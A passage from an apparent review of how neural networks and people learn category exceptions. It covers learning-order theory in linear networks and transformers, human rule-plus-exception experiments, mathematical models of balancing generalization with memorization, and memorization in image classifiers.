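If training stops too soon, the temporary error becomes permanent. In the 100-species world, the bird mode is half learned at 0.2τ and the flying–flightless mode at 3.0τ. A network trained only until 1τ therefore still predicts 0.88 for penguins, even though its error on the other 97% of species is tiny.

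Longer training does not always help. Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it does so at a rate λ, the growth equation becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a).

A mode of strength s now settles at s − λ, and a mode weaker than λ never grows. With λ = 2, the bird mode loses about 6% of its strength and the flying–flightless mode disappears. The network then predicts about 0.82 for "penguins can fly", no matter how long it trains.

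The theory depends on the strong assumptions that the network is linear, the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, the weights start small and learning is gradual. Photographs and sentences contain many correlated inputs, and a network that already holds a lot of knowledge, such as a language model late in training, can learn in quite a different order. Even in the theory, a linear network learns broad distinctions first only when they have the largest singular values. Saxe and colleagues constructed data in which neighbouring groups differ so much that narrower categories have larger singular values and are learned first. The best reason to take the theory seriously outside its assumptions is that Rumelhart's nonlinear network differentiates its concepts in much the same order.

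### Do transformers do the same?

In the most direct test, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026, *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*) trained 100 very small transformers on an artificial language with nested categories. Words from categories M, N, P and Q always appear in that order, but each group of ten P words can be followed only by its own ten of the 40 Q words. The models first learned that a Q word comes next, then which half of the Q words it comes from, and finally which ten. In one run these stages took about 24,000, 69,000 and 134,000 steps, respectively.

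Partway through training, the models overgeneralized. In an example from step 15,000, the 40 Q words filled the top 40 places in the model's ranking, but some that never follow the given P words ranked above some that do. Since only ten of the 40 are right, spreading the probability evenly over them would put three-quarters of it on continuations that never appear in training. The order of learning was the same for six other versions of the language with the categories rearranged. But these transformers had one layer and represented each word with only four numbers, and this limited capacity may be part of why they learned the finer categories late.

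Larger transformers learn facts about people in a similar order. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on generated biographies of invented people, which included details such as birthplace, university and employer. The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to learn which answer belonged to which person. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The model was slowest to learn about people who appeared rarely in the training data, as the linear theory would predict. When it started to learn about individuals, it also started to give overconfident answers about people who were not in the training data.

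Weak modes don't seem to fully explain the plateau. During it, the transformer was developing the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the answer. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The linear theory has no counterpart to these attention patterns, so the similar order of learning only partly supports its explanation.

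In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) studied ordinary English using 450 saved stages in the training of GPT-2 small. They compared the nouns it predicted after verbs of giving ("sold it to the ...") with those after verbs of motion ("walked to the ..."). Its predictions for the two classes began to differ about 50 training steps before its predictions for verbs within a class did. For verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both differences appeared at the same time. A simple model that only counted the words near each verb distinguished individual verbs before classes, so the text alone does not determine the order. These results are good evidence against the idea that the model learns verbs one by one and generalizes afterwards. But 50 steps is a small lead in a run of 400,000, and the experiment did not test exceptions.

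Other work on language models finds related patterns. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compared models' predictions with the frequencies of word sequences of different lengths. In transformers and other architectures, the predictions best matched the frequencies of short sequences early in training and of longer ones later. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) directly connects the order of learning to singular values. In its experiments on simple stories, models learned broad categories faster than narrow ones, and its analysis suggests that they separate verbs from other words before they separate tenses.

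The evidence is mixed. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed five grammatical phenomena during training. The model first mastered the test examples that its training data had exposed it to, and mastered the others later. If it had learned the general rule first, it should have improved on both together. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that language models switch suddenly between shallow and more general behaviour throughout training, for example from favouring what is true to favouring what merely sounds true, and then back. If the same happens with exceptions, a model could overcome an overgeneralization and later fall back into it.

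General patterns can also help correct overgeneralizations. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained models on conversations between children and their caregivers and found that the models avoided sentences such as "Tom laughed me". One theory is that a learner rejects "laughed me" after hearing the same verb in an alternative such as "she made him laugh". When the researchers selectively removed sentences from the training data, they found no such effect for individual verbs but did find evidence of a more abstract one. Such a learner may not need many examples of an exception if other exceptions follow the same pattern.

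The order of learning also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studies Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used for its V4 model. Muon rescales each update so that strong and weak modes grow at the same speed, so in a simplified version the weak modes finish first. For the four plants and animals, the prediction for "salmon can fly" therefore never rises above zero. It falls to about −0.26, because the bird–fish mode finishes before the broad modes do, and then returns to zero.

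This can make a network generalize worse. Dragutinović and colleagues trained linear networks on one simple task with seven input formats and seven output formats, but showed them only some of the pairings. The network trained with gradient descent learned the common task and handled the pairings it had not seen, while the one trained with simplified Muon memorized the training pairings and failed on the rest. The order in which gradient descent learns led it to the shared structure, though the same order makes it wrong about the salmon for a while. Muon does not always remove that order. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) shows that the noise from small training batches can bring back one-by-one learning, so whether a model trained with Muon temporarily makes the salmon error may depend on its batch size.

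## How people learn exceptions to a category

In the networks described so far, an exception shares weights or inputs with the regular members of its category, and training must gradually separate it from them. Psychologists have often proposed that people instead find a simple rule, notice the cases that break it and remember those cases separately. They test this account with invented categories, so they know exactly what each learner has seen. The evidence supports part of the account, but people also apply rules to exceptions they have seen many times.

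### Eight faces and a rule

In the standard task, a simple rule sorts most items into two categories, and one or two items break it. *Not All Exceptions Are the Same* describes a version in which students sorted eight cartoon clown faces. The faces differed in their side whiskers, which came in versions 1 and 2, and in their hair, eyes and mouth, which each came in versions x and y.

| Category | Face | Whiskers | Other three features |
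|---|---|---|---|
| A | Regular | 1 | x x y |
| A | Regular | 1 | x y x |
| A | Regular | 1 | y x x |
| A | Exception | 2 | y y y |
| B | Regular | 2 | x x y |
| B | Regular | 2 | x y x |
| B | Regular | 2 | y x x |
| B | Exception | 1 | y y y |

As a rule, A faces have whiskers 1 and B faces have whiskers 2. Each exception has the other category's whiskers. The remaining features alone do not show which category an exception belongs to, because both exceptions have the values y y y. To sort an exception correctly, a learner has to remember its whiskers together with at least two other features.

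The experimenters told the students which feature the rule used and encouraged them to memorize the faces that broke it. Each face appeared eight times, and the students were told the right answer after every response. In a later test without feedback, they classified 82% of the regular faces correctly but only 49% of the exceptions. In a memory test, they had to pick out a face from training shown beside a new combination of the same features. They did better on exceptions in this test, choosing correctly 63% of the time, compared with 47% for regular faces. Guessing would give 50%, so they remembered almost nothing about individual regular faces.

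### Three models of the learner

*Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning* (Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley, 1994) proposes RULEX, a model that closely follows the psychologists' account. RULEX first searches for a single feature that sorts every item. If there is none, it uses a feature that sorts most items and stores the ones that break the rule. It tries more complicated rules only if that fails too. With the clown faces, it would adopt the whisker rule and store the two exceptions. RULEX therefore predicts that people classify regular faces better than exceptions but remember the exceptions better, since someone using the rule has no reason to remember a regular face's hair or mouth.

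SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, groups items into clusters instead of using explicit rules. Each cluster records the average features of its members and their category, and the cluster that best matches a new item determines how the model classifies it. SUSTAIN starts with as few clusters as possible and opens a new one after a surprising error. Suppose it has one cluster for the regular A faces and another for the regular B faces. When A's exception first appears, its whiskers make it match the B cluster better, so the model classifies the face as B. After the correction, it opens a cluster for that face alone.

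Once an exception has its own cluster, it matches that cluster perfectly and the B cluster partly. A regular face matches only an average, because in the A cluster each of the other three features is x two-thirds of the time and y one-third. SUSTAIN therefore also predicts better memory for exceptions. It also predicts more errors in classifying them, because the B cluster still responds to A's exception.

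Kruschke, in *ALCOVE*, described a network that stores every training example, regular or not. Each example has its own hidden unit, which responds to a new item according to their similarity:

aⱼ = exp(−c Σᵢ αᵢ |hⱼᵢ − xᵢ|)

Here hⱼᵢ is the value of feature i in example j, xᵢ is its value in the new item, αᵢ is the attention to that feature, and c sets how fast similarity falls with distance. For each category, the model sums the units' responses, each multiplied by a weight, and a softmax converts the totals into probabilities. Gradient descent adjusts both the weights and the attention.

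The clown faces show how attention can produce an overgeneralization. If a mismatch on any feature counts as a distance of 1, c and every αᵢ are 1, and each example counts towards its own category with a weight of 1, then A's exception scores 1.15 for A and 0.77 for B. A regular A face scores 1.32 for A and 0.60 for B. Raising the attention on whiskers to 1.5 and lowering it to 0.5 on the other features increases the regular face's lead from 0.72 to 1.06, but the exception now scores 1.25 for A and 1.33 for B, so the network misclassifies it. Training can correct this by giving the exception's own unit a larger weight.

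Unlike the other two models, ALCOVE predicts that exceptions should be no more memorable than regular faces. This prediction is based on a face's total similarity to all the stored faces, which is the same for all eight (1.92 with equal attention) because each has the same set of distances to the other seven. The students' results contradict it but do not rule out every model that stores all its examples. Davis, Love and Preston (2012) point out in *Learning the Exception to the Rule* that versions with separate attention settings for each example make almost the same predictions as SUSTAIN.

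### Which exceptions people remember

*Not All Exceptions Are the Same* tested two other kinds of exception on new groups of students. One had the wrong whiskers for its category and new versions of the other three features. The second, the odd-ball, had four features that appeared on no other face.

| Kind of exception | Regular faces classified correctly | Exceptions classified correctly | Regular faces recognized | Exceptions recognized |
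|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature shared with the other category | 82% | 49% | 47% | 63% |
| Wrong whiskers, other features new | 85% | 65% | 51% | 67% |
| Odd-ball, every feature unique | 84% | 76% | 53% | 53% |

Students remembered odd-balls no better than regular faces, so breaking a pattern is not enough to make an item memorable. The memory advantage appeared only when students had to remember a combination of features to classify the exception, whereas any single feature identifies an odd-ball. SUSTAIN can handle all three kinds, but RULEX makes no clear prediction for odd-balls because it could either store them as exceptions or widen the rule to "whiskers 1 or 8".

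Most exceptions in real categories have some distinctive features. A bat, for example, flies like a bird, but its wings are membranes without feathers. The large memory advantage for exceptions in the classic experiments may therefore be less common outside the laboratory.

In *Mnemonic effect of category exception learning as a function of prediction error*, a 2026 study from Michael Mack's laboratory at the University of Toronto, Xie, He and Mack showed 71 people random facts about animals while they learned categories. People remembered facts better when these appeared on trials related to an exception that resembled the other category, but not on trials related to an odd-ball, an exception that merely looks odd. Exceptions that contradict what people believe about the categories thus seem to strengthen memory more than odd-balls do.

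### The hippocampus

The hippocampus is a brain structure essential for remembering individual events, so it is a natural place to look for stored exceptions. Davis and colleagues scanned people's brains while they sorted eight drawings of beetles with the same category structure as the clown faces. Each beetle appeared 30 times. People recognized exceptions 75% of the time and regular beetles 45% of the time. These results leave out seven people who still got at least half of the exceptions wrong in the last round.

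The researchers fitted SUSTAIN to people's answers and used it to calculate how strongly each beetle matched the stored clusters and how wrong the model's prediction was. Activity in the hippocampus and nearby regions rose and fell with the match while people looked at a beetle, and with the error when they received feedback. ALCOVE's error measure also fitted activity in this part of the brain, but its match measure did not. This is a fair test of the models' predictions about the brain because the researchers fitted both models only to behaviour. The results support the idea that people form distinct memories for exceptions, but they do not show that the brain opens clusters as SUSTAIN does.

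One theory is that, within the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus keeps similar experiences apart while CA1 represents what they have in common. In *Investigating the representational transformations underlying the learning of exceptions in visual categories* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), information about individual features increased in the dentate gyrus and decreased in CA1 as people learned exceptions, as the theory predicts. Not every study finds the hippocampus involved. In *How your brain learns penguins are birds*, Heinen, Lech and colleagues (2025) scanned 26 people during a similar task. People's answers increasingly fitted a model that stores individual examples, but a search of the whole brain matched that model to visual areas and not to the hippocampus.

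Gumus, Alizadeh Saghati and Mack (2026), in *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning*, examined the fibres that connect brain regions in 38 people. Those who learned exceptions better had more strongly aligned fibres in one set of tracts, including the fornix, the main output of the hippocampus. Those who learned regular items better had more strongly aligned fibres in a largely different set. The evidence that the two sets have different functions is weaker than this pattern suggests. In the exception tracts, the estimated slope relating fibre alignment to learning was 0.12 for exceptions and 0.07 for regular items. The slope for regular items was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but its confidence interval extended to 0.15, so the two slopes may be the same.

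### When people apply the rule anyway

When there are only two categories, any wrong answer on an exception is the answer the rule gives, even if the person was guessing. Accuracy near 50% could come from guessing, so the clearest evidence of overgeneralization is accuracy well below 50%. *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding* (Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack, 2021) reports one such case. People learned whether cartoon flowers preferred sun or shade, and each category had one exception that looked more like the other category's typical flower. One group saw the exceptions from the start, while the other saw only regular flowers until the second of three rounds.

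In the final test, the group that had seen the exceptions from the start got one of them right only about 31% of the time, although the experimenters had repeatedly given them the right answer. The group that first saw the exceptions later got it right about 70% of the time, but its accuracy on regular flowers fell from 68% to 62% during the round that introduced the exceptions. The order made no clear difference for the other exception, which more closely resembled its own category in a feature irrelevant to the rule. The experimenters did not ask people how confident they were, so we can't tell whether they were as sure of these errors as networks often are.

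Heffernan and colleagues then gave the same sequences of flowers to an existing neural network model of the hippocampus, without fitting it to people's answers. The model has one pathway that keeps memories distinct and another that lets them overlap. Like people, it did better on the troublesome exception when that exception came later, but it did not improve on the other one. A network can therefore reproduce both the human error and the benefit of learning the rule first.

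Asking people to explain why items belong to a category can make such errors more common. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013), in *The Hazards of Explanation*, taught people to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two types. Most vehicles of one type suited cold climates ("drives on glaciers") and most of the other suited warm ones ("used on safaris"). In one version, two of the ten broke this pattern, and the exceptions changed from round to round. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so people could get every answer right by memorizing the colours. Some participants had to explain aloud why each vehicle belonged to its type, while others said whatever they were thinking. After up to 15 rounds, 52% of the explainers had never sorted all ten correctly, compared with 25% of the others.

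In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer for most of the individuals, and this time the exceptions stayed the same throughout. People who explained each case as they learned it made more errors on the exceptions than people who expected to explain the cases later. This difference had appeared by the second round and was still present in the fifth and final round. When the patterns had no exceptions, explaining did not significantly affect errors.

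Both groups saw the same examples, so the request to explain must have changed their inductive bias. Williams and colleagues argue that a good explanation places a case under a broad pattern, so people trying to explain something look for such patterns and neglect details specific to one case. This can help when the apparent exceptions are only noise.

### Do people keep exceptions separate?

Researchers often say that people mark exceptions as exceptions, whereas neural networks blend them in with everything else. People's memory advantage for exceptions supports this view of people. So does Michael Erickson and John Kruschke's finding, discussed in *Category Exceptions Change Category Boundaries* (Savic and Sloutsky, 2022), that people tended to classify new items by the rule even when those items most resembled a known exception. They seemed to treat the exception as a single case with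 little bearing on other items.

Savic and Sloutsky's own experiments show that this isolation is incomplete. People first learned that pink shapes, mostly circles, belonged to one category and yellow shapes, mostly triangles, to another. Some then learned that a turquoise square belonged with the pink shapes. Afterwards they were more likely to put a turquoise triangle there too, although its shape suggested the yellow category. They still put a yellow square with the yellow shapes. Learning the exception therefore changed how people classified a new item, but this does not show that they had blended the exception with the regular items. A separate memory of the turquoise square could also lead people to group other turquoise shapes with it.

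*Developmental Differences in the Status of Category Exceptions* (Savic, Blanco and Sloutsky, 2018) provides better evidence of blending. Adults and four-year-olds learned two categories of artificial creatures, with feedback that described each exception as "a tricky one". When adults later classified new creatures, the defining feature of the regular members influenced them more than the corresponding feature of the exceptions. The children gave the two features about equal weight. In simulations with SUSTAIN, a model designed to separate exceptions, the adults' preference was strongest when one category's exception and regular members shared a cluster. The regular members were more common and so dominated that cluster. The adults' preference could therefore come from blending, even though it looks like a sign of separate storage.

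Xie and Mack (2022), in *Differentiating Exceptions in Rule-Plus-Exception Category Learning*, fitted the SUSTAIN model to 42 people's answers before and after they learned exceptions. In the fitted model, exceptions moved away from the regular members of both categories, as the contrast with networks would suggest. The regular members of the two categories also became more alike, but people still correctly classified 79% of the regular items they had studied, the same as before.

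In this experiment, every exception also had a different body colour from all the regular animals. Anyone who noticed this could have learned to reverse the usual answer for that colour. People correctly classified 70% of the exceptions they had studied but only 53% of new ones, which is no better than guessing. They had apparently learned particular exceptions but not that the colour identified them.

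Networks can also learn exceptions. A network with a separate weight for penguins can treat them differently from other birds, and the transformer trained on artificial instructions overgeneralized at first but eventually learned its exceptions. People in the face and beetle experiments had help that networks rarely get, because the experimenters told them the rule and advised them to memorize whatever broke it. The students who sorted the clown faces still got about half of the exceptions wrong.

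## Mathematical models of learning a rule together with its exceptions

In the bird network with a shared weight and a penguin weight, learning that penguins cannot fly does no lasting harm to the network's answers about other birds. The effects of learning an exception are harder to separate in larger networks, because most of their weights affect many answers at once. Two mathematical models from 2026 are simple enough to show both whether a network remembers its exceptions and how much remembering them harms its other answers. Both models keep the network's features fixed, train only the weights that combine them into an output, and include the exceptions in the training data.

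### One upset in a league table

Cheng and Lippl (2026) studied rankings in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*. Suppose nine teams are ranked from 1, the strongest, to 9, the weakest. The network is trained only on neighbouring pairs, so it learns that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and so on. It is then tested on whether it can infer that 2 beats 6. Psychologists call this *transitive inference* and have studied it in people, monkeys, fish and wasps. The regularity is that the higher-ranked team wins. Cheng and Lippl added one exception to the training data, that 6 beats 4, which creates a loop because 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6.

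No ranking can produce all three results in the loop, so a successful network has to memorize them individually and still infer that team 3, above the loop, beats team 7, below it. That inference does not strictly follow, but Cheng and Lippl defend it with poker hands, whose chances of beating one another also contain loops. When they sampled sets of hands with this structure, the usual order mostly held outside the loop.

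The network outputs a score f, which is positive if it favours the first team. For a pair that was not in the training data, the score is just a difference in rank:

f = rⱼ − rₖ

For a training pair, the network adds something specific to that pair:

f = m·y + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ)

Here y is 1 if team j won in training and −1 if it lost. The ranks correspond to the shared bird weight, and the term m·y corresponds to the penguin weight. Confidence is the size of the score, which is a margin, not a probability.

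The balance between the two parts depends on the features and on regularization:

m = α/(α + 1/c)

The *conjunctivity factor* α measures how far the features treat a pair as a unit. If a pair's features have similarity 1 with themselves and 0 with those of a pair that shares no team, then α = 1 − 2s, where s is the similarity between the features of two pairs that have one team in the same position. When α is 0, the features describe each team separately, and the network can only rank the teams. When α is 1, every pair has its own unrelated features, so the network is a lookup table and cannot generalize to new pairs. A standard network with one hidden layer has an α of about 0.15. The other quantity, c, is the effective regularization parameter, and a larger c means a weaker penalty on large weights.

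With α = 0.15, m is 0.60 at c = 10 and 0.13 at c = 1. If the ranks contradict a training result by a gap g, the network still recalls the result when m > (1 − m)g, which is equivalent to g < m/(1 − m) = αc. The network therefore recalls an exception if the ranks contradict it by less than 1.5 at c = 10, or by less than 0.15 at c = 1. These limits alone don't determine what the network gets wrong, because the ranks also depend on α and c.

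### Why one exception bends the ranking

Once the pair-specific part is worked out, the ranks are the numbers that minimize

Σ (1 − (r_winner − r_loser))² + ρ Σ rⱼ², with ρ = 2(α + 1/c)/(1 − α).

The first sum runs over the training results and favors ranking each winner one point above the loser. The second penalizes large ranks. The solution for α = 0.15 follows.

| Team | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
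|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| c = 10 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.06 | −0.21 | 0 | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.35 | −0.85 |
| c = 1 | 0.29 | 0.06 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

The ranks fall from team 1 to team 4, rise through the loop, and then fall again. Team 6 ends up above team 4, which matches the exception, but the rise contradicts the ordinary results that 4 beats 5 and 5 beats 6.

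The training results explain this. Team 4 has one win and two losses, while team 6 has two wins and one loss. Teams 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 have one of each. As ρ grows, each team's rank depends more on its own wins and losses and less on those of teams further along the chain. The ranks of neighbouring teams also shift. Team 3 falls because beating team 4 now counts for less, and team 7 rises because losing to team 6 now counts less against it.

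Cheng and Lippl explain the bend as a compromise between a penalty on the pair-specific corrections and a penalty on the ranks. If only the corrections were penalized, the ranks would be flat across the loop, which minimizes the corrections. If only the ranks were penalized, the teams above the loop and the teams below it would each have ranks centred on zero, and the ranks would climb steeply in between. The penalty on corrections is heavy when α is small, which keeps the loop fairly flat, and weakens as α grows, which lets the ranking bend.

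### Three ways it can turn out

In the nine-team league, the network correctly favours team 3 over team 7 as long as ρ is below 1. Without regularization, this requires an α below one third. The table below gives the scores for four settings. A negative score means a wrong answer.

| α | c | 6 beats 4 (exception) | 4 beats 5 (trained) | 3 beats 7 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | no penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.04 |
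| 0.02 | 5 | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 0.40 | −0.002 | −0.04 |

With α = 0.5 and no penalty, the network memorizes the whole loop but gets the new pair wrong. With α = 0.02 and c = 5, it generalizes correctly but memorizes only part of the loop. It succeeds at both tasks with α = 0.15 and c = 10. With a penalty ten times stronger, it fails at both, though only narrowly on 4 against 5.

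The network recalls the exception in every row, but that single exception distorts the regularity around it, so the network loses ordinary results nearby. This is nearly the reverse of saying "goed", where the regularity overrides the exception. The model is still useful for thinking about overgeneralization because it shows that a network can't always keep an exception separate from the regularity.

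Cheng and Lippl also found that adding ordinary teams above and below the loop makes generalization across it much harder, while lengthening the loop has less effect. The network ranks the upper half of the league above the lower half mainly because team 1 never loses and team 9 never wins, and the influence of these two teams fades with distance. When the league contains no exception, a network of this kind never gets an unseen pair wrong at any α below 1.

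### Language models and the league table

To see whether real networks behave this way, Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned four small language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, with one to four billion weights each. They trained the models on questions about whether one sports team would beat another or whether one poker hand was likely to beat another. Some of the teams were real, and others had invented names, such as the Marysville Mudskippers. Each experiment used 50 or 100 random orderings. The results are mainly accuracies, which give little information about the models' confidence.

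When there was no exception, the models generally inferred unseen results correctly. When there was one, they still did well on pairs from the same side of the loop, but their accuracy on pairs from opposite sides varied widely and was sometimes worse than guessing. Within the loop, the models remembered the exception better than the two ordinary results, as the theory predicts.

When the researchers trained only a model's final layer and increased the regularization, its answers on 3 against 7 eventually became systematically wrong. Its answers on 1 against 3 got worse but never fell below chance. This match is not very surprising, because the theory describes almost exactly this kind of training, with a final layer learned on fixed features. It is more impressive that adding ordinary teams also harmed performance more than lengthening the loop did when all the weights were fine-tuned. The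 theory fit less well for low-rank adaptation, a less resource-intensive method that restricts how the weights can change. Tightening that restriction often improved performance, whereas stronger regularization made it worse.

### A rule plus random facts

We can infer little about categories with many exceptions from a league with one upset. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a task that can have any number of exceptions. The idea came from a conversation between Zdeborová and ChatGPT-4o, which first attributed it to a nonexistent 2022 paper by three real researchers.

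Each example is a long list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule, which multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and takes the sign. For the remaining fraction ε, which Farné and colleagues call facts, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The data don't indicate which labels are random. The network must recall the label of every fact it trained on and also apply the rule to new examples. Statisticians have long studied the same data as a rule with noisy labels, but they usually treat the noise as something to ignore.

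Suppose there are 1,000 examples and ε is 0.1, so 100 of them are facts. About 50 of these facts agree with the rule by chance. A network that has learned only the rule, and learned it perfectly, gets those 50 right and the other 50 wrong. Its error is about 50% on all facts, but 100% on exceptions, which are the facts that contradict the rule.

The simplest learner here has one weight for each input dimension. It can represent the rule exactly but has no additional weights for storing the facts. If it minimizes squared error, it can recall all the facts only when there are no more examples than weights. When there are exactly as many examples as weights and no regularization, it recalls every fact but does no better than guessing on new examples.

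### Private memory and regularization

More features give a network room to store the facts. Farné and colleagues studied networks with a layer of random, untrained units. When this layer is very wide, the network is equivalent to a kernel method, which answers by comparing a new input with every training example, using a similarity formula (the *kernel*). Only two properties of the kernel matter in this task: the strength μ₁ of its linear part, which can learn the rule, and the strength μ⋆ of everything else.

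Two long lists of random numbers are nearly uncorrelated, so the nonlinear part of the similarity is negligible between different examples, but not between an example and itself. The model can therefore use the nonlinear part to memorize each training example separately, including the label of a fact, with almost no effect on new cases.

For squared error, the regularization λ that gives the fewest errors on new examples is

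λ = μ₁²(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1) − μ⋆²,

or as close to zero as possible if this is negative. With ε = 0.1 and μ₁ scaled to 1, λ and μ⋆² should add up to 0.94. For learning the rule, it makes no difference how that total is divided. The random labels would distort the rule if the linear part had to fit them, so something else has to absorb the mismatch. Regularization does so by letting the network get some training labels wrong, and private memory does so by storing them. That is why a penalty that helps with the rule can hurt recall of the facts.

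The table gives the formulas' results for data with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per input number. "Erf" and "ReLU" are two common kinds of hidden unit.

| Network | Private memory (μ⋆²) | Facts wrong, almost no penalty | New cases wrong, almost no penalty | Facts wrong, best penalty for the rule | New cases wrong, best penalty for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 20% | 22.9% | 24% | 20.8% |
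| Erf units | 0.09 | 0% | 22.1% | 17% | 20.8% |
| ReLU units | 0.36 | 0% | 21.2% | 1% | 20.8% |
| Best kernel | 0.94 | 0% | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% |

All four networks can learn the rule equally well, so a test on new examples alone would not distinguish them. At that setting, the linear network gets nearly a quarter of the facts wrong, while the best kernel gets none wrong. The network with erf units loses a sixth of the facts when its error on new examples is reduced by 1.3 percentage points. Someone who tunes regularization on held-out data, as is standard practice, would lose those facts without noticing.

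With too much private memory (μ⋆² above 0.94), the network still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well, because it stores as private detail some of what it should learn as part of the rule. The best μ⋆² rises with the share of facts, to about 5.3 when half the labels are random, but does not depend on the number of examples. A network with a finite number of random units recalls every fact only if it has enough units. Results are similar with hinge loss, another common training objective, except that no kernel is quite the best at both learning the rule and recalling the facts.

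In the ranking task, m is also a share of this kind, equal to the pair-specific memory α divided by the sum of α and the penalty 1/c. Regularization can help on one kind of new case and harm on another, because this sum affects generalization differently in the two models. A moderate sum protects the rule when the facts are scattered randomly, but any increase in the sum makes the network worse at comparing teams across the loop when a chain has one exception.

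All of these kernel methods learn slowly from data that contain facts. With squared error, quadrupling the data eventually halves their error on new cases, whereas it would quarter the error of an ideal statistical learner. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can learn at the faster rate while recalling the facts. Recalling a randomly assigned label also can't improve the network's answers on new cases, although memorizing a rare but genuine example sometimes does.

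### Networks that learn their own features

Both models leave out how ordinary networks adjust their features during training. An earlier study, *To grok or not to grok* (2023), trained whole networks on algorithmic tasks after corrupting some of the labels. Without regularization, the networks could learn the rule and also memorize corrupted examples. With weight decay, or with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, they often learned the rule and applied it to every corrupted example, even though training had repeatedly supplied a different answer. Regularization therefore made the networks more likely to overgeneralize the rule to examples in the training set. Very strong weight decay ruined performance on everything.

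Farné and colleagues got a more encouraging result with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were 1,228 photographs of cars, a fifth of the training set, with random labels. They trained each network without regularization, then froze its features and refitted only the final layer with penalties of different strengths. They measured errors but not confidence.

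With random features, the penalty that gave the fewest errors on new cats and dogs made the network forget a substantial fraction of the cars. A two-layer network that had learned its features did better on both counts but still forgot some cars. A four-layer network, at its own best penalty for new cats and dogs, recalled every car's label and made far fewer errors on the new animals. The researchers caution that depth may not be the reason. They also applied the penalty to all the weights throughout training, which is closer to normal practice. The results showed the same pattern, but several of those runs stopped before training had settled.

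The cars also make the task easier than most problems with exceptions because a car looks nothing like a cat or a dog. A network can learn to handle cars separately, and a random label on a car does not contradict anything it has learned about cats. A cat labeled as a dog would be a closer parallel to the penguin. The corrupted labels in *To grok or not to grok* are more like that because they directly contradicted the rule, and regularization often erased those exceptions completely.

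### Exceptions outside these models

Neither model covers exceptions that were never in the training data. Private memory affects the output only for inputs the network has already seen, so the regularity alone determines the answer for a new pair of teams or a new list of numbers. Such a network could store the fact that one penguin does not fly and still predict that the next penguin does.

These models also lack exceptions that form a pattern of their own. Cheng and Lippl's league has a single upset, and exceptions set by coin flips have no pattern by design. Real exceptions often follow patterns, which is how the 1986 verb network could produce "wept" without training on "weep".

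## Unusual photographs and memorization in image classifiers

Memorizing the label of an unusual photograph can be worthwhile, unlike memorizing a random label. An image classifier sorts photographs into a fixed list of categories, and most photographs in a category look alike in some way. Bottles usually stand upright and forests are usually green, so a fallen bottle and a burning forest are exceptions. Researchers have trained thousands of networks on different subsets of the same photograph collections to see what difference training on such an exception makes.

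Classifiers typically get 95 to 100% of their training photographs right, even on tasks where they get only 50 to 80% of new ones right. They must therefore have memorized many training labels, including wrong ones. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that memorizing is often the best a learner can do, whereas textbook theory treats it as a fault that regularization should prevent.

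### The price of ignoring one photograph

Feldman treats each category as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, differ by species, angle and whether the bird is in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. The learner has no advance information about how common each one is, and it cannot reliably label members of a subpopulation until it has trained on one.

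Suppose a photograph is the only one of its kind among n training photographs. If its subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all photographs, a learner that gets this kind wrong will misclassify about one new photograph in n. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, the mistake costs almost nothing. A single photograph does not show which is the case, so the learner has to go by the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once:

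τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is a subpopulation's frequency and E is the average over subpopulations. The chance that a subpopulation supplies exactly one of the n photographs is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, and the extra α in the numerator is the share of new photographs at stake. Feldman's theorem, in its simplest form, is

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off training photographs the learner gets wrong).

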